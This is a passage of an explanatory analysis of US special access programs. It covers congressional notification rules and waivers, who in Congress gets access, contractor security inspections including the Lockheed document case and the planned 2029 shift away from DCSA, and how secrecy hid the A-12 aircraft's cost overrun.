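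A contractor employee must immediately tell her company's program manager, or another suitable company official, about any litigation that may pertain to the SAP. The SAPCOs then have 48 hours to alert the Pentagon's lawyers.

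## Which members of Congress are told?

For most special access programs (SAPs), any member of the defense committees could have access. A physicist who wants to report her secret Navy program to Congress has to find someone there who already has access to it. The main law, *Special access programs* (10 U.S.C. § 119), which Congress enacted in 1987, defines the defense committees as the Senate and House Armed Services and Appropriations Committees, plus the defense subcommittee of each Appropriations Committee. It applies only to the Pentagon. Other laws cover SAPs elsewhere in government, and the intelligence agencies have separate rules for their own compartments and for covert action.

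### What the Pentagon has to report

By March 1 each year, the Secretary of Defense must send the defense committees a report on the Pentagon's SAPs. The report must give the total requested for them in the President's budget. For each program in that budget, it must briefly describe the program and its major milestones, state its cost in every past year, and estimate its total cost and its costs for the current year, the budget year and each of the four years after that.

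A committee could use these reports to follow the wake sensor's cost from its first year and see when the estimate jumped. But Section 119 does not require the Secretary to report how the sensor performed in tests, what the lawyers thought of it, or how many people have access. An archived SAP would presumably no longer appear in the report, because the program-by-program part covers only programs in the budget.

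A second report, due on February 1, covers SAPs that are new to the committees. For each one, the Secretary must justify its SAP status, estimate its total cost, and identify existing programs or technologies that resemble it or have a similar mission.

The Secretary must also tell the committees at least 14 days before changing a SAP's classification or making classified information about it public. In exceptional circumstances the Secretary can report later, but must still do so before the change or release and explain the delay. If the Pentagon changes its policy or criteria for designating SAPs, the Secretary must promptly notify the committees and give the reasons, but can do so after the change.

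The last rule is that the Pentagon may not start a SAP until 30 days after the defense committees receive notice of it. Without this rule, the committees might not hear about a program that started on February 2 until almost a year later. The committees can't veto a program during the wait, and Congress can rarely pass a law or cut the program's funding within a month. Their influence in those 30 days therefore comes mostly from the Pentagon's need for their support on the next budget.

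### What the waiver covers, and what it leaves out

The Secretary can waive a requirement to include "certain information" in the first three kinds of report if including it "would adversely affect the national security". He must decide case by case and give the omitted information and his justification to the chair and the ranking minority member of each defense committee. The ranking member is the senior member from the party that does not control the chamber.

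Under section 119, the committee leaders are entitled to everything that the Secretary leaves out of the reports on a waived SAP, including the cost history and the list of similar programs. The waiver therefore reduces only the number of people who are told. The Federation of American Scientists makes it sound broader by describing waived SAPs as exempt by statute from the normal congressional notification requirements. However, the Secretary can use the waiver to prevent an adverse effect on national security, a much lower standard than the "exceptionally grave damage" that justifies a Top Secret label.

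The waiver covers subsections (a), (b) and (c), which require those three reports, but does not mention subsection (f), which contains the 30-day wait. On a plain reading, the Secretary must therefore give notice and wait even when he intends to waive a program.

The omission looks deliberate. In 1999 Congress passed a law on nuclear-weapons SAPs with a nearly identical waiver, plus a sentence that lets the official in charge waive the waiting period as well. The same act amended section 119, which still has no such sentence.

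Ordinary committee members may learn little under the rule. If the Secretary wanted waived status for the wake sensor, a letter with a nickname and a date might be enough, because subsection (f) does not specify what the notice must contain. Even that letter would reveal to a whole committee that an unacknowledged program exists, while the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction gives only a few people on each committee access to a waived SAP. The Pentagon would have to either send a notice that is hard to reconcile with its own instruction or treat a notice to the committee's leaders as a notice to the committee.

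The second course is much more likely. The Department of Defense's older regulation had officials report waived SAPs case by case to "appropriate members of Congress", at the specific direction of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. A waiver would also have little purpose if every member had already heard about the program. The counterargument is that section 119 uses "the defense committees" for the wait but the chair and ranking member of each committee for the waiver, and lawyers usually assume that different words in the same statute mean different things.

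On either reading, the committee leaders should get 30 days' notice. But Section 119 has no penalty for failing to give it, and a committee member who never received notice would not know there was anything to complain about.

### How many people that makes

Section 119 lists six panels, including the two defense subcommittees. Each has a chair and a ranking member, for twelve seats in total, but the usual figure for a waived SAP, given by the Federation of American Scientists, is eight people.

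The usual count of eight probably leaves out the leaders of the full Appropriations Committees. The Air Force's *Special Access Programs* (2017), a policy directive, lists only the defense subcommittees on the appropriations side, which leaves four panels with two leaders each. The count is also eight if the same people lead each Appropriations Committee and its defense subcommittee. The statute therefore entitles between eight and twelve members to information about a waived SAP, depending on how many of them hold two posts.

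The 2024 instruction authorizes access to waived SAPs for the chair and ranking member of each committee, and also for its staff directors and one designated security manager. The Department of Defense's 2010 directive included the staff directors but not the security manager. If "staff directors" means one for each party, five people on each panel have access, which makes 20 people for four panels or 30 for six. For a program the Pentagon has designated as intelligence-related, the two intelligence committees would add ten more people, four of them members of Congress.

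These totals are larger than the usual eight, but nobody on the list can bring in a colleague without approval from the Secretary, who waived the program, or the Deputy Secretary. A chair who doubts the wake sensor's physics would need that approval to consult another senator with an engineering background or a committee aide who specializes in submarines.

Even fewer people receive the budget justification materials for a waived SAP, which the Pentagon sends Congress each year to explain what it wants the money for. Under the 2024 instruction, officials present these materials only to the committee staff directors. The chairs and ranking members are still entitled to the information in the annual report, but the instruction does not include them in the presentation of the justification materials.

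The 2010 directive also kept all waived material that the Pentagon submitted to Congress in Pentagon custody, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approved a copy elsewhere. Anyone who wanted to compare one year's cost estimate with the previous year's would normally have needed the Pentagon to produce both. The 2024 instruction's chapter on Congress doesn't repeat the custody rule. The Pentagon-wide SAPCO now manages the delivery of SAP material to the committees, accredits the secure rooms where they keep it and, under the Pentagon's 2024 directive, records what Congress has received.

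### Other members, staff and auditors

The Department of Defense's instruction sets different rules for different people in Congress:

| Person | SAPs that are not waived | Waived SAPs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the defense and intelligence committees | All within the committee's jurisdiction | All within the committee's jurisdiction |
| Other members of those committees | All within the committee's jurisdiction | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
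| Committee staff | One person per party on each committee may get access to all within its jurisdiction | Staff directors and one security manager; others only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
| Other members of Congress | Possible, after the Pentagon consults defense committee leaders | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
| One aide to each of the four party leaders | All | Unclear |
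| A member's personal staff | None | None |
| GAO staff | For specific projects | No separate rule |

The intelligence committees can see only the SAPs that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense has designated as intelligence or intelligence-related.

Members of Congress must meet the same access conditions as everyone else, including signing a nondisclosure agreement, and the Pentagon-wide SAPCO handles their paperwork. In September 2021, Deputy Secretary Hicks stopped requiring members, defense and oversight committee staff, Senate-confirmed appointees and senior White House officials to complete a five-question screening form, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Removes Screening Questionnaire on Special Access Program* (2021).

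A member with access to an umbrella also gets access to everything beneath it except waived sub-compartments. A senator could therefore study the undersea-warfare umbrella carefully and have no way of knowing that the wake sensor was missing.

The staff rules may be the tightest constraint on members. Senators usually rely on their own aides for difficult subjects, but personal staff can't have SAP access. A senator on the Armed Services Committee therefore depends on one committee aide from each party, who may have to cover every non-waived SAP the committee oversees. The 2010 directive let staff directors exceed this limit if they could justify it, but the 2024 instruction doesn't include that option.

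The rules for members outside the defense and intelligence committees became looser. In 2010, they needed approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to see a SAP. The Pentagon-wide SAPCO director can now approve access after consulting the chair and ranking member of the relevant defense committees in the member's chamber. If one of them objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides, so committee leaders can delay a request but can't block it themselves.

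The rule for party leaders' aides is probably badly drafted. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker and the House minority leader may each nominate one aide for access to "all DoD SAPs". The neighboring paragraphs cover only non-waived SAPs, but this one has no such limit. Read literally, it would give the Speaker's aide access to waived programs, even though the instruction does not list the Speaker among the people who may see them. The Pentagon would probably apply an earlier paragraph instead, which restricts waived SAPs to committee leaders and a few of their staff.

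GAO can get access only for a specific project. Before granting it, the SAPCO director must consult the leaders of the defense committees, unless a law has assigned GAO the work. These rules make it hard for GAO to find a problem that nobody in Congress suspects.

### New work inside an old program

Section 119 requires the 30-day wait for "a special access program", without distinguishing large programs from small ones. The Department of Defense's older regulation repeated the rule in the same general terms. The 2024 instruction states this requirement only for new umbrellas, the top tier, although it also counts every compartment and sub-compartment as an individual SAP.

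If a sub-compartment is a SAP, the law seems to require 30 days' notice to Congress before the Navy gets one for the wake sensor. But the instruction's step-by-step procedure doesn't include that notice. The Pentagon may send it anyway, since the instruction also commits the department to "conform to all congressional reporting requirements". Or it may treat the umbrella as the program and the lower tiers as parts of it. This reading is possible because Section 119 never defines a special access program. It would greatly reduce the number of notices, since new umbrellas are expected to be rare under the instruction.

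It is also unclear when Congress must be told. The wake sensor already has SAP protection while it waits in the Transitional Repository for a decision. The instruction's glossary says the repository temporarily holds "DoD SAPs", which suggests that a SAP has already started, but the procedure does not require notice to Congress at that point. Under the older regulation, a prospective SAP could have extra security for up to six months, but officials could not normally spend money on it directly, apart from minor security costs, until they had notified Congress. The 2024 instruction has no matching limit on spending.

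If the sensor joins an existing SAP, the preferred option under the instruction, no new SAP starts, so neither the 30-day wait nor the February report on new programs applies. This is reasonable for a small addition, since the committees would gain little from a formal notice every time an engineer improved a radar coating. However, the test is whether the new information is similar to what the SAP already protects, regardless of cost, so an expensive sensor could join the same way.

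The instruction requires the Pentagon-wide SAPCO to notify the defense committees of changes to the information that SAPs protect, and to notify the intelligence committees when the information relates to intelligence. It sets no deadline for the notice and does not specify its contents. The requirement appears in a paragraph about what happens after the Deputy Secretary makes a decision, so it may not apply when the SAPCO director approves an addition without him.

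The March report would be the backstop. It would show the committees the wake sensor's cost, probably as part of the figures for the SAP it had joined, but someone would have to notice that an old program had suddenly become more expensive and ask why. The older regulation had a more direct check. It required each service to certify every year that it had no unreported SAPs or "SAP-like programs", or else explain any it had left out. The 2024 instruction doesn't require this certificate.

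### The parallel laws

Like section 119, four other laws require annual reports, notice of new programs, 14 days' notice of reclassification, and a 30-day wait. They differ in who receives the information and how officials can avoid sending it.

The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* covers SAPs at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. SAPs at other departments, such as State, Justice and Homeland Security, come under section 3348 of title 50. The Pentagon's lighter controls, called alternative compensatory control measures, come under section 119a of title 10. The newest law, from March 2022, is *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*.

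| Programs and law | Who gets the reports | What a waiver does | Can work start before the 30 days are up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon SAPs (10 U.S. Code 119) | Defense committees | Sends the withheld information to committee leaders only | The law has no exception |
| Pentagon alternative measures (10 U.S. Code 119a) | Defense committees | Sends the withheld information to committee leaders only | Yes, if waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage, with notice within 10 days of the start |
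| Nuclear-weapons SAPs (50 U.S. Code 2426) | Defense committees | Sends the withheld information to committee leaders only | Yes, if the wait would adversely affect national security |
| Other departments' SAPs (50 U.S. Code 3348) | Party leaders, the committees that authorize and fund the department, and each chamber's government oversight committee | Sends the withheld information to the same people, outside the report | The law has no exception |
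| Everything left over (50 U.S. Code 3348a) | The four party leaders | There is no waiver | The law has no exception, and nobody may spend money before briefing the leaders |

The emergency rules don't match how sensitive the material is. The Pentagon can start a program under its lighter controls early only if delay would cause exceptionally grave damage. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration can skip the wait under a much milder test. That official must still give the committee leaders the information, but the law sets no deadline. For the Pentagon's most secret weapons programs, the text allows no early start.

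The waiver in section 3348 does not let a department keep a detail from the committees that receive its annual report. A department head who withholds a detail from the report must give it, with a justification, to the same leaders and committees. A department might still prefer to deliver the detail separately, perhaps in a secure room.

The 2022 law covers any "similar sensitive program established anywhere in the Federal Government", including one that the President orders, so it would seem to cover a secret project run from the White House. The four party leaders are a smaller audience than even a waived SAP has, and they have less time than a specialist committee to examine a technical program. But the law gives officials no way to withhold anything from them.

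The 2022 law has a gap because it requires reports only from parts of government that the other laws don't reach. It exempts the Pentagon, the nuclear agency, the intelligence agencies and the departments under section 3348. If a president ordered the Pentagon to run a secret project and the Pentagon never designated it as a SAP, the project would fit the 2022 law's definition of a program, but the law would not require anyone to report it. Section 119 wouldn't clearly apply either.

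### Presidents who treat notice as a courtesy

Congress has also required advance notice in the annual defense appropriations acts. The act for 2002 barred the use of funds to start a SAP until "30 calendar days of congressional session" had passed after the notice, according to Coherent Babble, a website that collects George W. Bush's signing statements (a president's written comments on bills he signs into law). Because only days in session count, a long recess could extend the wait well beyond a month.

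Bush (2003) explained his objection to the limit in full in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*. He wrote that the President's power to classify information comes from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. He said the government could give advance notice "in most situations as a matter of comity", or courtesy between branches, but a president might sometimes have to act promptly, especially in wartime. Bush (2004), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, made the same objection to the next year's act, and Bush (2006) repeated it in a later volume.

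Donald Trump used almost the same words in May 2017 (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). He expected to give notice in most situations "as a matter of comity" but said he would treat the requirement in a manner consistent with his constitutional authorities. Both presidents objected to the spending limits, but their reasoning would apply equally to the wait in section 119.

The argument relies on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a worker who was denied a security clearance. The Court wrote that the power to classify "flows primarily" from the Constitution and exists apart from any explicit grant by Congress. The presidents' versions leave out the word "primarily". The case was also not about what Congress is entitled to know.

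The federation's main reply was that a president can have this power without Congress's permission and still be bound by a law that regulates how he uses it. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court wrote that Congress could have set its own classification procedures, subject to whatever limits executive privilege might impose. Congress has done so for nuclear-weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act. The federation concluded that the notice requirement appeared well within Congress's power. This seems the better reading, although a president could still base an argument on the Court's mention of executive privilege, and neither case decided whether he must give notice of a SAP.

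The White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), on the defense authorization act for 2026, similarly describes a longstanding view that advance notice provisions apply only when notice is "feasible" and consistent with the President's constitutional powers. The passage is about advance notice in general and doesn't mention SAPs.

None of these statements identifies a program that started without notice, though outsiders would hardly expect one to. The presidents' complaint about speed has some merit, because section 119 has no emergency exception. Congress could add one by copying the exception for alternative measures, which allows an early start in a true emergency and requires notice within ten days. That would not satisfy a president who believes notice is optional, but he would have fewer good reasons to withhold it.

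Congress has mostly responded with more legislation, and it kept putting the limit in appropriations acts after Bush objected. The Federation of American Scientists' *White House Rebuffs Declassification, Disclosure Requirements* points out that signing statements do not by themselves change the law, that national security operations depend on funding from Congress, and that Congress can compel disclosure of the information it needs. The 2022 law went further than section 119 by combining a ban on spending with an explicit reference to programs that the President orders. Its text doesn't mention signing statements, so it may not have been a direct response to them.

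A few months earlier, in December 2021, Congress had added another rule to section 119a, the law on alternative measures. It bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from taking any action that would limit the defense committees' access to classified programs, expressly including SAPs. The rule covers programs the committees already had access to when it became law and later programs within their jurisdiction.

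The new rule is hard to reconcile with the waiver in section 119, which exists to limit what most committee members can see. Because Congress left the waiver in place, the Secretary can argue that he may still restrict a new program to committee leaders. His position would be much weaker for a program that the full committees already knew about in December 2021, since giving it waived status would cut off most of the members who had access to it, which the 2021 rule appears to forbid. Those members would also be better able to object because they would remember the program.

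## Who inspects the contractors?

Security inspectors check whether contractors protect classified material, for example by keeping drawings in a safe. The Pentagon's reports to Congress give a SAP's cost and the expected date of its next milestone, but they don't cover contractor security. For most classified contracts, the inspectors come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency outside the military services. For many SAP contracts, they come from the service or office that sponsors the program, and sponsors are due to take over inspections for all SAP contracts by July 2029.

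### An ordinary cleared company

DCSA administers most of the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order created to replace the separate programs agencies ran for their contractors. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA covers 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts, including those of 35 agencies outside the Pentagon. A company enters the program when DCSA grants it a facility clearance, and an AI company taking on classified work would normally enter the same way. The company must then follow federal rules for protecting classified material and watch for insider threats among its staff.

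DCSA's inspectors are supposed to review a company every 12 months if it holds classified material on site or has foreign ownership that needs special safeguards, and every 18 months otherwise. One inspector can review a small company in a day if it stores nothing classified, while a large plant may need a team that includes computer specialists. The inspectors rate the company and set deadlines for fixing any weaknesses. If the company doesn't protect classified information properly, DCSA can bar it from new classified contracts and eventually revoke its clearance.

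Much of this oversight depends on contractors reporting their own security violations. DCSA had 815 violations on record during fiscal year 2025, and contractors had reported most of them. Many were "spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified computer system.

The contract determines who inspects. The contracting office attaches a security form, the DD Form 254, which states what classified access the work needs and names the company's "cognizant security office", normally DCSA. The form can also remove parts of the contract from that office's inspections, which is called a carve-out, and name who will inspect them instead. DCSA still inspects the company's other classified work, so its inspectors could visit the wake sensor's plant every year and never enter the room where engineers are building the sensor.

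For an unacknowledged program like the wake sensor, the form itself can be classified. The Department of Defense requires officials to give such forms to the office responsible for inspection. For acknowledged SAPs, new forms go through a shared electronic system, with the SAP rules in a separate addendum, unless the company's link to the program is under cover. The National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), from the committee that advises the government on industrial security, records a participant's complaint that some services used the system and others didn't. DCSA's representative replied that it was still mandatory.

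### How the exception grew

Before August 1965, each military service handled security at its own contractors. The Pentagon then put nearly all of its contracts under a single system to avoid inconsistent rules and duplicated work, especially for companies with several military customers. The Defense Investigative Service (DIS), a forerunner of DCSA, later ran that system. The services kept control of certain SAPs because these programs were few and especially sensitive, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1986).

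The Defense Investigative Service (DIS) counted 63 carve-out contracts, those removed from its inspections, in 1971 and 1,061 in 1987, according to GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989). The count grew by about 19 percent a year, and the true total may have been much higher. GAO had estimated in 1983 that there were probably several thousand, and in 1986 it believed the number was still rising rapidly. DIS and GAO may have used different definitions, but DIS was also poorly positioned to count contracts it did not inspect.

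GAO reviewed these contracts in 1982, visiting 40 contractors and 20 Pentagon offices and installations in five states. It published its conclusions in *Further Improvements Needed in Department of Defense Oversight of Special Access* (1983). The Pentagon agreed to inventory carve-outs each year and check then that continuing ones were still needed. It also agreed to approve contractors' requests for special access before DIS processed them.

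But the Pentagon refused to let DIS inspect carve-out contracts and check that companies could account for their classified documents. It gave six reasons, three of which GAO later singled out: DIS didn't have enough staff, a program's own security officer knew the work better, and outside inspectors would add to the number of people with access. The Pentagon did change its regulation to make each service or office inspect its own carve-outs twice a year, as DIS did elsewhere.

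### The missing documents at Lockheed

In 1986, Lockheed employees worried about document security at one of the company's California plants contacted a House subcommittee. The subcommittee asked GAO to investigate a large SAP there, and GAO testified roughly two and a half weeks later. As a condition of access, GAO agreed not to identify the program or the service in charge.

The investigators reviewed records at the program's main document control station and at 17 of its 53 substations, and tested the records at six of them. They also compared the program with Lockheed's other classified work, which used a document system of basically the same design.

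| | Lockheed's regular classified work | The special access program |
|---|---|---|
| Government inspection | DIS inspected twice a year | The program office made no periodic inspections of the document system |
| Inventories | Staff said they counted everything before each DIS visit | The company had skipped required counts at most substations |
| Result | GAO's limited tests found documents properly accounted for | Lockheed reported 1,460 discrepancies among about 40,000 items |

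A discrepancy did not necessarily mean that a document was lost. By mid-July, Lockheed had finished investigating 235 discrepancies and said it had accounted for 224, nearly half of which had turned up at substations. It believed that staff had accidentally destroyed seven of the other 11, and it could not find the remaining four. GAO had not had time to verify any of this. The Pentagon and Lockheed said that, to their knowledge, none of the missing documents had been compromised.

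The records were a bigger problem. When employees could not remember destroying a document, or thought they had done so by accident, staff prepared forms certifying its destruction, sometimes a year or two after the supposed date. GAO also saw signed and witnessed forms for material that no one had destroyed yet. Some documents had never been entered in the control system, so they could have disappeared without leaving a gap in the records.

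Lockheed's security staff told GAO that they took extra care with the company's regular work to avoid a bad report from DIS, which suggests why inspections helped. But the comparison covered only one company, and inspection was not the only difference between its regular and special access work. Lockheed didn't have to run a document control system for its special access work until 1980, and it later cut its document control staff while the program grew. GAO did not know whether the case was typical.

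The program had a permanent government security representative at the plant. In February 1986, the representative asked Lockheed for 18 months of inventory reports. Lockheed could not produce them and offered to count everything within a year, but the representative rejected the offer. Lockheed first assigned fewer than three full-time staff to the job, then raised the number to between 25 and 30 after Congress got involved. The representative seems to have been overworked and inexperienced in information security, and GAO reported no sign of a cover-up. The case is better evidence that sponsors can lack the time and skill to inspect than that they hide bad news.

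### Later checks, and a secret verdict

Two Pentagon review bodies, in 1984 and 1985, also recommended giving DIS a larger role. The Army handed all its security inspections to DIS in 1987. The Air Force and Navy mostly had not done so, GAO reported in 1989 after examining about 30 SAPs for developing and buying equipment. Those two services had also failed to send required annual reports on security and audits to the Pentagon official responsible for monitoring compliance. Comparing the Army's contractors with those of the Air Force and Navy would have tested outside inspection better than looking at one Lockheed plant, but GAO's public summary doesn't include that comparison.

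The best test of sponsor inspection may be the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* (2019), report 2019-054, but its results are secret. From October 2017 to December 2018, the inspector general examined whether the services' and defense agencies' inspections of their SAP contractors were protecting facilities, information and technology. The evaluation concentrated on contracts removed from the oversight of the Defense Security Service, now DCSA.

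The team used the Pentagon's standard SAP inspection checklist at contractors' sites to examine how companies tracked top secret material, trained staff, controlled access and protected computers and buildings. The sites were not a statistical sample, so the results could not have given a reliable failure rate for all SAP contractors. The inspector general reported no work on the subject in the previous five years.

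John Greenewald, who runs the document archive The Black Vault, obtained the report through a Freedom of Information Act request in August 2019. The released pages describe the method but omit the findings and even the number of contractors under each service. The inspector general's office said that releasing the rest could seriously damage national security. That is a reasonable concern if the report describes weaknesses that a spy could exploit, but a total or an overall judgement seems much easier to release. The report also had an appendix of best practices, so the evaluators evidently found some things done well.

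### Ending DCSA's role by 2029

In September 2024, the Department of Defense decided to extend sponsor inspection to all SAP contracts. Any service or defense agency that still uses DCSA for these inspections must name another inspecting office and complete the change by July 2029. The new office must at least match the standards and inspection frequency in the federal rulebook.

Before the change, a sponsor needed the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense to approve a carve-out. Under the new policy, sponsors no longer have to justify excluding DCSA from a particular program. Someone who thinks outside inspection would help, perhaps because a contractor has a poor record, would need an exception to the policy.

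The paragraphs that order the phase-out don't give a reason for it. DCSA's workload is a plausible one, since the Pentagon had already cited a shortage of inspectors in 1983. The GAO figures show a similar problem, but they cover DCSA's inspections as a whole and don't show how well it inspected SAPs.

In fiscal year 2023, DCSA completed about a third of its required reviews. It told its superiors that year that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared companies, and asked for 436 staff in addition to the 394 it had working on industrial security. By September 2025, the Pentagon had not adopted any version of the proposal, which officials told GAO lacked supporting data. DCSA added staff in 2025, but more than half of the new positions were at headquarters.

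DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025, some of them remote. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, so each gets a review about once every two years and eight months on average. DCSA officials said they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year that a review was late. The Lockheed comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the phase-out than it seems, because DIS was visiting Lockheed every six months. A sponsor that inspected its SAP contractors once a year would be inspecting them more often than DCSA reviews the average company.

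The required frequency may also change before 2029. The intervals of 12 and 18 months come from a separate Pentagon manual, and officials told GAO they were considering changing the intervals when they rewrote it. They were also considering giving the military departments more industrial security work in general. In March 2026, the Pentagon's representative told the advisory committee that the new manual was about to go out for comment.

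### Should sponsors inspect their own programs?

The Pentagon's 1983 argument about familiarity is still good. Someone who knows the wake sensor can tell which of its documents would most help an enemy submarine, and a DCSA inspector would need to be read in to learn this. Sponsors may also already have security staff at the plant, so removing DCSA can spare the company a second inspection of the same contract.

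A company with several sponsors could lose this saving. If the wake sensor's contractor also had Army and Air Force SAPs, three offices might inspect its SAPs while DCSA continued to review the rest of the plant, which is close to the arrangement the Pentagon abandoned in 1965. When programs with different sponsors share a secure room, the 2024 instruction allows for a written agreement between the sponsors. The agreement might also settle who inspects the room, but sponsors would have to negotiate this case by case.

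At a March 2026 meeting recorded by the National Archives, industry member Leonard Moss said companies were receiving conflicting directions, with too few technical specifications, on how to destroy computer equipment from SAPs. He said individual government representatives were making their own decisions. The Pentagon's representative, Jeffrey Spinnanger, acknowledged real problems but thought a specialist group was a better place to discuss the details than a public meeting.

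DCSA is inconsistent too. Industry members gave it a list of practices that differed between regions, and it started to work through them. But industry only had to take the list to one agency. After 2029, a company with the same complaint about SAP inspections may have to persuade several sponsors to agree.

The conflict of interest is real, though it worries me less than the divided records. A program manager who reports missing documents invites questions about the program, possibly just before Congress votes on its budget. DCSA has less to lose from a bad report because its budget doesn't depend on the wake sensor. The 2024 instruction bars sponsors from naming DCSA, but its paragraphs on the handover don't require the new inspectors to be independent of the program's managers.

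Sponsors could solve much of this by choosing an office outside the program's chain of command. The Air Force may already do something similar. For the 2019 evaluation, the Department of Defense Inspector General interviewed staff at the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, which investigates crime and espionage and is not responsible for buying weapons.

Record sharing may be harder to fix. Military departments have told GAO that they already have trouble seeing DCSA's findings about companies that work for them. If DCSA found forged destruction forms in a company's ordinary work, the office inspecting the wake sensor would want to know immediately. DCSA would also want to know about forgeries in the wake sensor work, but the sponsor might be unable to explain how it knew.

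It is unclear how far the handover has progressed. At the March 2026 meeting, industry's opening reports, Spinnanger's update and the main DCSA update covered many complaints about industrial security but did not mention the 2029 deadline. This may mean that companies are content with the change, or that sponsors have not yet told them who their new inspectors will be.

### What a carve-out leaves in place

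A carve-out changes who inspects a contractor's security, but the contractor is still subject to security rules and cost audits. An inspector who checks safes and access lists would not normally judge whether a program is worth its price, and other officials were responsible for judging whether the A-12's contractors could build the aircraft on budget.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which examines contractors' costs, audits SAPs, as do the Pentagon's inspector general and the services' own audit agencies. The number of Pentagon audit and inspection bodies reviewing SAPs grew from two in 1978 to eight by the time of GAO's 1989 summary, while carve-outs also increased. However, auditors could not always get their staff into programs promptly, and the Secretary of Defense had to reaffirm his support for the inspector general's access. If access takes months, auditors can still examine the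 bills, but the company may already have spent the money.

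## How did secrecy hide the A-12's cost and delay?

The A-12 Avenger II was a stealth attack aircraft that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas developed for the US Navy to replace the aging A-6 Intruder on aircraft carriers. It was a SAP from the start. The Navy cancelled it in January 1991, before the contractors had finished building one. The Navy, the Pentagon's inspector general and GAO all investigated and published accounts, so outsiders know far more about this failure than about most SAPs. Several people had spotted the overrun months before Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney assured Congress that the program was on course.

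### A fixed price for an unproven aircraft

The Navy signed the development contract on January 13, 1988. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives its terms. The target price was $4.379 billion, made up of $3.981 billion in costs and $398 million in profit, and the ceiling price was $4.777 billion. The government would pay 60 percent of any overrun between the target and the ceiling. The companies would pay the other 40 percent and everything above the ceiling. They had to deliver eight flight-test aircraft and five ground-test articles, with a first flight in June 1990.

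The companies had too little experience with the composite materials that a stealth aircraft needs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). They were also competing against each other for an Air Force fighter, and a Pentagon analyst told the magazine they held back technology that could have helped the A-12.

The magazine reported that the aircraft was 8,000 pounds over its planned weight. The inspector general confirmed that it would exceed the contract's weight limit but gave no figure, and the Navy replied that it had "reluctantly accepted" the increase. GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990) criticized the Navy for giving the extra weight too little attention in its cost projections. By the time the program was canceled, the first flight had slipped to September 1992, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991).

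The contractors, the Navy and Pentagon reviewers never agreed on the size of the overrun. The contractors' last estimate of the contract's cost was about $5.4 billion, while the Navy program office's was $7.5 billion, or $2.7 billion above the ceiling. Independent cost estimators in the Pentagon put the development effort at $10.6 billion, including the government's own costs. The comparable Navy figure was $8.4 billion. The independent estimates ranged from $9.5 billion to $17.4 billion, depending on when the aircraft flew and how much work remained then. The Navy objected that the estimators had reached $10.6 billion by assuming a sudden collapse in the contractors' efficiency. The inspector general thought even the Navy's figure was too low, because the Navy had assumed that the government would accept a worse aircraft than the contract described.

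### What the contractors' reports showed

The contractors sent the Navy monthly cost performance reports, which compared the work they had finished with the money they had spent. Analysts summarize such reports with a cost performance index, the planned cost of the finished work divided by its actual cost. By late 1990 the A-12's index had reached 0.71, meaning that each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work.

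The simplest forecast of a job's final cost divides its total planned cost by the index. For the A-12, $3.981 billion divided by 0.71 is about $5.6 billion. By this rough method, any index below about 0.83 meant a forecast above the ceiling. The contractors' final estimate was lower than $5.6 billion, so they apparently still expected to become more efficient.

The cost data were good, and Navy reviews in December 1989 and February 1990 concluded that both companies were using their cost control systems properly. The Navy program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, received the cost reports every month and forwarded them every quarter to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which kept them under special access procedures. Gary Christle ran the Pentagon's cost management office, which routinely analyzed such reports on large contracts, but he had no access to the A-12's.

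People who did have access noticed the problem first:

| Date | Source of the warning | Estimate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | About $200 million over the ceiling | Elberfeld gave his superiors a lower figure |
| August or October 1989 | The Pentagon Comptroller's staff | $500 million over, and a year late | The Comptroller's office withdrew the warning after the Navy Secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief disagreed |
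| March 1990 | Christle, newly read in | At least $1 billion over | The acquisition chief relied on the contractors' assurances |
| April 5, 1990 | McDonnell Douglas's own internal estimate | Over the ceiling | The company did not use it in its payment requests |

The inspector general gave both dates for the Comptroller's warning. The Navy analyst's figure was cautious because it was based on the contract's average performance, and recent work was going worse than that. She told investigators it was the lowest forecast she could provide.

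### From the analyst's desk to Congress

In December 1989, Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, including the A-12. The review's working group discussed the A-12 on January 5, 1990, and Navy officials strongly assured it that the contract would finish below the ceiling. Donald Yockey, deputy to acquisition chief John Betti, later wanted cost data on each program, and he got Christle's office access to the A-12 program on March 26.

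Christle took a day or two to compare the A-12 with earlier aircraft at the same stage and conclude that it would end up at least $1 billion over the ceiling. The inspector general also credited him with finding that the program was at least a year late, but the Pentagon's research director said Christle's analysis had not covered the schedule.

Officials mentioned the overrun to Cheney twice, putting it at "a few hundred million" dollars on March 28 and $1 billion on April 5. They presented it as a risk, without special emphasis. Betti later said Christle was very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12.

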